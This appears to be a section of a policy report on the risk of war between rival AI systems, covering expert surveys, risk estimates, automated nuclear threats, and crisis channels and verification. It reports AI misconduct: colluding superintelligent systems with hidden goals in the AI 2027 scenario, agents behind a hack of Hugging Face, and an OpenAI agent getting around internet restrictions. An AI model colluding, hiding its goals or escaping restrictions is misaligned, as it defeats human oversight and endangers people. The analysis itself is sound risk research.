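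The wording also excludes part of the danger, because humans' deliberate actions had to be the immediate cause of the war. That covers leaders who choose war after AI has raised tensions, but not automated forces that start fighting before any leader decides to. Some respondents seem to have noticed this gap. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin found that their answers under "something else" included failures of automation between AI systems.

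### Later surveys

The 2023 AI Impacts expert survey mentioned earlier asked about a related danger, human extinction. One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that the survey speculated about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Answers to such a question can't show whether respondents had war, a pandemic or loss of control in mind.

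Two smaller surveys covered more specific risks. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Onderco and Zutt in which a large majority of 85 experts thought emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a United Nations survey in which 44% of 27 experts called the malicious use of AI by terrorists "very likely" and the other 56% called it "somewhat likely". Neither result is an estimate of how much the risk would rise or how many people might die.

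None of these questions isolates the interaction between AI systems. An expert who worries about inadvertent escalation may be thinking of two systems that provoke each other, or of one faulty warning system. A forecasting panel could ask about each case separately, specifying a date and a minimum number of deaths.

### An estimate that half the danger is not loss of control

An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that about half of the existential risk from AGI comes from something other than loss of control. The essay assumed that someone builds AGI by 2070.

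1. The authors took forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, and adjusted them with a model of when AGI will arrive. This gave a 26% chance of a catastrophe related to AGI.
2. They divided these catastrophes among sixteen kinds of world, according to whether competition was intense, whether AI improved quickly after reaching AGI, whether one system dominated, and whether AI systems had the goals their makers intended.
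3. For each kind of world, they judged how many of the catastrophes would involve loss of control and how often humanity would recover.

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The "half" comes from the first row. Among all catastrophes, other causes account for 65%. That figure is more relevant to a war or pandemic that leaves survivors who can rebuild.

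"Other causes" is still a broad category that includes a single state or terrorist group misusing AI. The essay's numbers give a narrower estimate for worlds with several AGI systems that all have the intended goals. In one such scenario, competition is intense (60%), progress after AGI is slow (50%), several systems exist (70%) and they have the intended goals (35%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 7% of all the catastrophes. Adding the three similar scenarios brings the total to about 17%, or an overall chance of about 4%. Even this is too high for conflict between obedient AI systems, because it counts every catastrophe that happens while such systems exist, whether or not their interaction caused it.

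Nearly all of these inputs are guesses. The authors pointed out that reviewers who applied another model of AI risk got answers that differed by a factor of about a million. A biosecurity specialist who criticised the essay thought that ordinary precautions against pandemics would also work against one made with AI. The authors replied that AI might produce very unfamiliar strains, though they were unsure how. They also conceded to the specialist that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work.

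### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues asked whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts are much less important as a source of catastrophe. They examined nine ways an increase in these conflicts could raise the risk. For the first six, they used a British intelligence scale that assigns numerical ranges to words such as "likely".

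| Pathway | Main counterargument | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers back opposite sides and end up fighting each other | Proxies let them compete without fighting directly | Somewhat likely to raise the risk of great-power war |
| Changing alliances and disinformation destroy trust | AI can also help verify information | Somewhat likely now, likely later |
| Wars serve as testing grounds and speed up an arms race | New weapons may favour defence | Faster arms race likely; effect on war uncertain |
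| Terrorists learn skills in war zones | Only ordinary skills have spread so far | More successful attacks highly likely in future |
| AI helps terrorists plan | They still need materials and must avoid detection | More attempts and successes likely in future |
| AI helps armed groups cooperate | Distrust and rivalry remain | Realistic possibility; low confidence |
| Armies deploy AI before it is safe | War may make them prefer reliable systems | Plausible but highly conditional |
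| Weakened governments give AI more power | AI could support officials instead of replacing them | Plausible; depends on context |
| Failures become harder to notice and stop | Satellite images and AI could improve monitoring | Most speculative |

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the rate of great-power wars from direct escalation by multiplying the number of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and the share of those that nobody manages to calm down. They don't put numbers into the formula, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 2% of those come close to a great-power war, and diplomacy prevents 90% of those wars. That gives 60 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012 great-power wars a year, or one about every 83 years. If AI reduced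 the success rate of diplomacy from 90% to 80%, great-power wars would become twice as frequent, the same effect as doubling the number of smaller conflicts.

The Cold War is the strongest evidence against this pathway, since it had dozens of proxy conflicts and none became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that people barely contained some of the dangers, citing 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. They also credit direct communication between the superpowers, hours to decide, and patrons' looser control over their proxies with helping to prevent escalation, and they doubt that all of these would survive AI-enabled conflict. Their worry is reasonable, but if people dismissed nearly three false alarms a week for eight years, the safeguards may have been quite strong.

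The war in Ukraine is their main example of a testing ground. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia's Lancet drones carry computer modules that recognise targets in the last stage of flight. By 2025, groups of Ukrainian drones could coordinate an attack among themselves after an operator had chosen the target. Both sides already use AI against each other, but in none of these examples did interaction between the two sides' systems widen the war. Cheap drones also inflict ruinous losses on massed tank attacks, which favours the defender and could make war less attractive.

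The terrorism pathways mostly involve misuse, and there is limited evidence that AI has contributed. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this growth came before reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's forces to learn to fly drones. Several people used AI to plan attacks in 2025, but there is little sign that it made the attacks more effective.

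Only the last pathway deals directly with interaction between AI systems. A proxy war may involve many systems from different suppliers, working for several governments and militias. Kempkey and colleagues argue that these systems could escalate or collude in ways that inspecting each one separately would not reveal. Outsiders might lack reliable information from the war zone, be unable to tell which system was responsible, or have no authority to shut it down. These difficulties are plausible, but the paper gives no real case of such a failure.

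Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support treating smaller wars as a minor source of catastrophic risk, at least where great-power war and terrorism are concerned. Their method can't support a conclusion this strong. They rate their confidence that a risk would rise, not how much it would rise, so a "highly likely" increase could be tiny. They also don't estimate the risk from great-power conflict, which they would need for a comparison. The paper still gives a good reason to watch smaller wars closely, because AI systems controlled by opposing sides already encounter each other there.

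### Automated nuclear threats

An adversary may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch automatically would do so regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating the launch makes the threat more effective.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order.

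The researchers surveyed two samples of the British public and one sample of members of Parliament (MPs). They asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
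| Was the automated threat more credible? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to attack when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

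*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers' summary for a wider audience, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first of the three samples clearly showed both effects, and over 40% of respondents in that sample supported attacking despite the automated threat. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, but the advantage is modest and unreliable.

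A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system existed and was switched on, whereas the respondents read in the scenario that intelligence agencies had confirmed this. And answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to risk a nuclear attack on one's own country.

### When two automated threats meet

The respondents faced an automated threat from only one side, so they could still back down. If both sides have automated their threats, both may be unable to back down.

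Suppose NATO has secretly set up a system to send strike aircraft as soon as Russian troops cross the Estonian border. Russia, unaware of this, activates its own system and invades. NATO's system sends the aircraft, and Russia's system detects them and launches a nuclear weapon. Both systems have done what their controllers asked, although each threat was meant to deter the other side so that it would never have to be carried out. The two commitments were incompatible, and Russia might not have invaded if it had known about NATO's system.

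Two automated systems would also make accidents more dangerous. Suppose each has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, and each responds automatically to a nuclear attack. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 2%, and any such launch would lead to a nuclear exchange. A precaution could also set off the systems. In the first section's story, South's adviser recommended spreading the air force over several airfields, which a system like the one in the survey might classify as deploying strike aircraft.

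An override would let a leader stop the launch, but an opponent who knew about it might take the threat less seriously. The survey gives mixed evidence on how much this matters. For the second and third samples, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs then showed a significant increase in willingness to back down, but the public did not. In another experiment, researchers could tell respondents that Britain also has an automated system, and vary whether each government can override its own.

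### Written scenarios

A scenario is a detailed story about how a catastrophe might happen. Unlike a survey, it has to connect its steps, so readers can check whether each one would plausibly lead to the next. The author decides what everyone does, whereas in a wargame the players decide.

Martin wrote or outlined a scenario for each type of disaster he considered. In the "60 Second War", the United States and China compete over Taiwan and AGI. Their arms race produces biological weapons, swarms of AI-driven drones and new kinds of nuclear weapons. China then invades Taiwan, and the resulting global war is more destructive than a nuclear war would be today.

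Martin rates AI-related war as moderately plausible and highly severe, and considers it the biggest threat among the types of misuse he examined. He reasons that war has often made new technologies destructive, and that some dangerous uses of AI, especially in biological weapons and cyberattacks, seem possible soon. But he scored the scenarios by what he calls initial intuition and judgement, so the scores show which dangers he thought deserved more study.

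*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a catastrophe in which rival countries' AI systems collude instead of fighting. In one of its two endings, America and China each rely on a superintelligent system that secretly has its own goals. The two systems make a deal and design a successor together, which both governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. The successor instead serves the two systems' goals, and it later releases several pathogens and kills almost everyone.

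A jointly built successor is one of the remedies from bargaining theory. In this story it keeps the two systems from fighting each other, but it excludes the people they were supposed to represent. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion. The story is a warning to governments that might let their AI systems negotiate in ways that people cannot follow.

Changing one step of a scenario can show what the catastrophe depends on. If both systems in *AI 2027* had intent alignment, their successor would enforce the treaty their governments wanted and have no reason to release the pathogens. The catastrophe therefore results from loss of control, even though two rival systems bring it about together. In Martin's outline of the "60 Second War", AI could obey its controllers throughout and the war would still happen, because China's decision to invade starts it. AI raises the stakes and supplies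 the weapons. The outline illustrates how AI could make a war worse, but it offers much less insight into whether AI systems would provoke one.

A scenario can expose a missing step or show where someone could have intervened, but it can't show how likely the catastrophe is. Added detail often makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. But many different sequences could lead to a war or a pandemic, so the low probability of any one of them doesn't mean the overall risk is low.

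## Prevention: agreements, crisis channels and verification

Measures that could prevent a war between rival AI systems range from one-sentence promises to treaties with inspectors. Some have Cold War precedents. Nearly all of those designed for AI are too new to have a track record, but we can ask how they would have worked in past incidents.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The least demanding measure is a promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have explicitly made this promise, out of nine nuclear-armed states. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. China followed on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed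 the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Biden and Xi's sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who personally orders a strike because of a false AI-generated report would not break it. The American wording also requires a human in the loop for the information that reaches the president, but that human can still pass on a machine's mistake. Fujimoto and Benz describe JADC2, a Pentagon strategy for connecting forces on land, at sea and in the air. It relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. AI could therefore influence what a president believes about an attack without anyone breaking either commitment.

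Presidents Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

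Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one version, humans take part in any military decision AI makes. In the other, also reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, no major military operation begins without a human. Taken literally, the first version would forbid the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The second would allow any number of small automated actions, including the instant counterattacks on computer networks that could start a flash war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

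Outsiders can't check any of these pledges. A launch system that needs an officer's approval looks the same from a satellite as one with a hidden automatic mode, and a software update could turn one into the other. The outside world learned of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system only in the 1990s. An inspection thorough enough to rule out an automatic mode would probably also show inspectors how to disable the nuclear command system, so no state is likely to allow one.

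Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch may hold because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. The temptation to automate is strongest for a state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build its Perimeter launch system. A public pledge also gives government officials an argument against anyone who proposes automatic launch. The pledges are therefore worth having, but a rival can't rely on them in a crisis.

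### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Both governments worried that a captain might start a war that neither of them wanted, and in May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its main rules were:

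- Ships that manoeuvre close to each other take steps to avoid collision and use agreed signals.
- Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them.

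According to an often-quoted American count, dangerous incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. This is only one side's count, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was not the only thing that changed in those years. But relations in 1983 were as bad as at almost any time in the Cold War, so general goodwill can't explain the drop. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

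The agreement was easy to keep because neither navy had to give up a ship or reveal a secret. It was also easy to enforce because a captain could photograph a violation and identify the other ship by its hull number. A similar agreement for AI might forbid agents from entering networks that control nuclear weapons or power stations, but the victim might detect an intrusion without knowing who was responsible, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

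### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI".

By early December there seems to have been no public report that the channel was working or had been used. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears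 to have published a result since. The only reported outcome from November is the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen.

US-China relations have also worsened. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Washington warned American companies on 30 November about doing business in China, and that Beijing accused Washington of "smearing". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

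The governments have not announced some important details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. So far Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade negotiations, have been in charge. Responding to an AI incident that looked like an attack would require military officers as well. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

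Specialists disagree about the threshold for using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial messages, while a high one might exclude minor intrusions that make a government suspect something worse.

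If the July attack had hit a Chinese company, Beijing could have used the channel to ask about it, but Washington would have had no answer until OpenAI discovered its agents' role. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. OpenAI could not have reported what it didn't know, but such a rule might have brought the suspicious activity of 27 June to the government's attention. A good official would have told Beijing that Washington did not know and was looking into it, which is less dangerous than a sincere denial that turns out to be false.

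Even a true explanation might not have convinced Beijing, because a government that had ordered the attack would lose nothing by blaming a runaway agent too. To be convincing, Washington would have had to add something that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the agents' activity logs or a full list of what they had stolen. Handing over logs would also reveal how the agents hack, so conditional disclosure, an idea from bargaining theory, might help.

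A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, and the yearly naval meetings are a good precedent. The two governments could also test the channel with unannounced drills. One side would report an invented intrusion, and both would measure how long it took to reach an official with authority and to find the company responsible.

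### How a state could show that it is holding back

A crisis channel can help states explain an accident, but it can't reassure a state that expects its rival to get AGI and use it to destroy that state. This fear gives the state a motive for a preventive attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reduce the fear by showing that it would not threaten other nations' survival, even if its AI systems made that easy.

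Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first is that AI could make the gains from breaking a promise much larger than any penalty. Suppose breaking a public promise not to attack a rival would do 20 units of damage to America's reputation, and attacking would gain it 5 units today but 100 once it has powerful AI. The promise is credible today, but an aggressive government would gladly make it and wait to attack until it had powerful AI. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and an adversary that has lost all its power can't punish anyone.

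The second difficulty is that governments change. Suppose a rival is 95% sure that the present American government means what it says, but thinks each of the next four elections has a 15% chance of producing a government that would break the promise. The chance that the promise survives all four is 0.95 × 0.85⁴, or about 50%. Power may also change the people who have it, and nobody has had as much power as these systems might give.

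Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, though. To attack, an adversary would have to fear that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that America will be that country, and that America would use the advantage to destroy others. Suppose the adversary will attack only if it thinks the chance of all three is above 10%. If it is certain of the first two, America has to persuade it that the chance of the third is below 10%. If it gives the first a 50% chance and the second 60%, their product is 30%, so America only has to get the third below 33%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is hard to demonstrate in the worst case but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. A temporary assurance may also be enough if the adversary expects to catch up.

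Public promises are one way to provide such assurance. Patell and Guest also consider changing the rules on who in government may use powerful systems and start wars, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. But a rival can't tell whether the armed forces' own model follows a published specification. Stronger measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it difficult or impossible for America to destroy its adversaries, though these partly depend on technology that doesn't exist.

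Nobody has tried this strategy with AI, but researchers could at least test the milder measures with a survey like the one on automated nuclear threats. They could describe different assurances to Chinese security experts and ask how likely an American attack would seem given each one.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit America, and not just its adversaries, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even for the winner. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win.

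American officials are sending a different signal. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the country's best protection was for its laboratories to keep a substantial lead and that "there's no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was talking about defence against cyberattacks, and he was partly right, because defenders do need good AI. But a Chinese planner who worries about a decisive American advantage will hear that America intends to be first. Statements by companies may have the same effect. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who saw a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

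### What an agreement could verify

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its ban gives countries little assurance that others are complying. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do something harmful, and methods for reading a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

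Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because negotiations are slow and the technology could change before they end. In the meantime they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. Their historical argument is sound within its limits, but the nuclear treaties are in decline, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The paper argues for research and does not offer a method that inspectors could use now.

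What inspectors could count depends on what an agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders could count | How a state could cheat | What inspection could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of very capable systems | Advanced chips, data centres, electricity use | Hide chips or rent computing abroad | Where to aim an attack; how the models work |
| Dangerous abilities | Results of agreed tests | Submit a weaker model | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
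| Weapons that attack without approval | Drones and launchers, but not their software | Change the software after the visit | Tactics and communication links |
| Automatic nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Keep a hidden automatic mode | How to disable the command system |

Chips are the best thing to count when verifying a treaty, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and training a leading model takes a great many. But the count has to be nearly complete. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone from using more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A state with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. If it hid only 10,000 of them, it could still reach the limit in 289 days using those alone.

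Suppose inspectors visit every three months, with a 50% chance each time of finding the hidden chips. They make three visits before the training ends, so they have an 87.5% chance of catching the cheat in time. Whether that deters cheating depends on how much the state would gain from it. If the state would lose 5 by getting caught and gain 10 by succeeding, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 67%, so the inspections deter it. If it would gain 100, because the system promises a decisive advantage, the chance of detection would have to be above 95% to deter it. An agreement like this would be least reliable when states believed that the winner would take everything.

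American export controls are the closest real attempt to keep track of chips, and their record is mixed. They kept China from buying the most advanced American chips, but Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia that had those chips. This exploited a gap in the rules, which Washington moved to close in November 2026. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a US investigation into possible chip smuggling. A treaty would have the advantage of both governments' agreement, but a government that cheated might have its own chip factories.

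In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that might let inspectors check a training run without learning a company's secrets.

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint can't be used to reconstruct the model.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer proves that its record would have produced those fingerprints, by repeating parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

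This could detect forbidden work at a declared data centre, but not at one unknown to inspectors. Rival states have not tried it, and building computers that both the United States and China trust would be hard.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was a small trial of inspection. It revealed facts that embarrassed the company, but OpenAI had invited the investigators and had a say in what they published. A foreign inspector would be less welcome and have more reason to suspect that information was missing.

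Treaties bind governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. Governments can impose a treaty's limits on their companies by law, as they do with chemicals and nuclear material, but they can do little about groups that operate in secret or countries that haven't signed. As models get easier to train, more of these groups and countries will be able to build dangerous ones, and counting chips will reveal less.

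### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, some of the companies in the race called for it to slow down. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to any of the steps.

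OpenAI also said it would pause, on its own, training and other work involving tools for its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was a response to particular failures, and it shows that a leading company can stop for a while even in a race. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns.

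Some employees went further than their companies. NDTV reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, and former employees of AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing in October. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal for mutual sabotage, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

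President Trump mostly opposed AI regulation. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It does not limit the pace of development. In Shenzhen he said America opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, though he also called for care. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he seems not to have said which.

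China has been more welcoming in public, though it has not offered to slow down. In September its foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue with America but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The main objection to a slowdown is that it would let a rival take the lead. This is a serious problem for one company, since its competitors could overtake it within months. The US government's version of the argument is weaker. Bessent has said that China is probably many years behind in chips, and if so, America could slow down for a while and still be ahead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how a large lead can leave room for caution. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks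 China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that case a unilateral pause would be riskier for America, though China might also have more reason to fear what happens if it fails.

A pause that each country keeps only while the other does would avoid much of this objection. The United States would lose little by offering one, because it could resume as soon as China refused or broke the deal. But it would have to detect a breach quickly, and a state with 10,000 hidden chips could complete most of a training run before inspectors found them.
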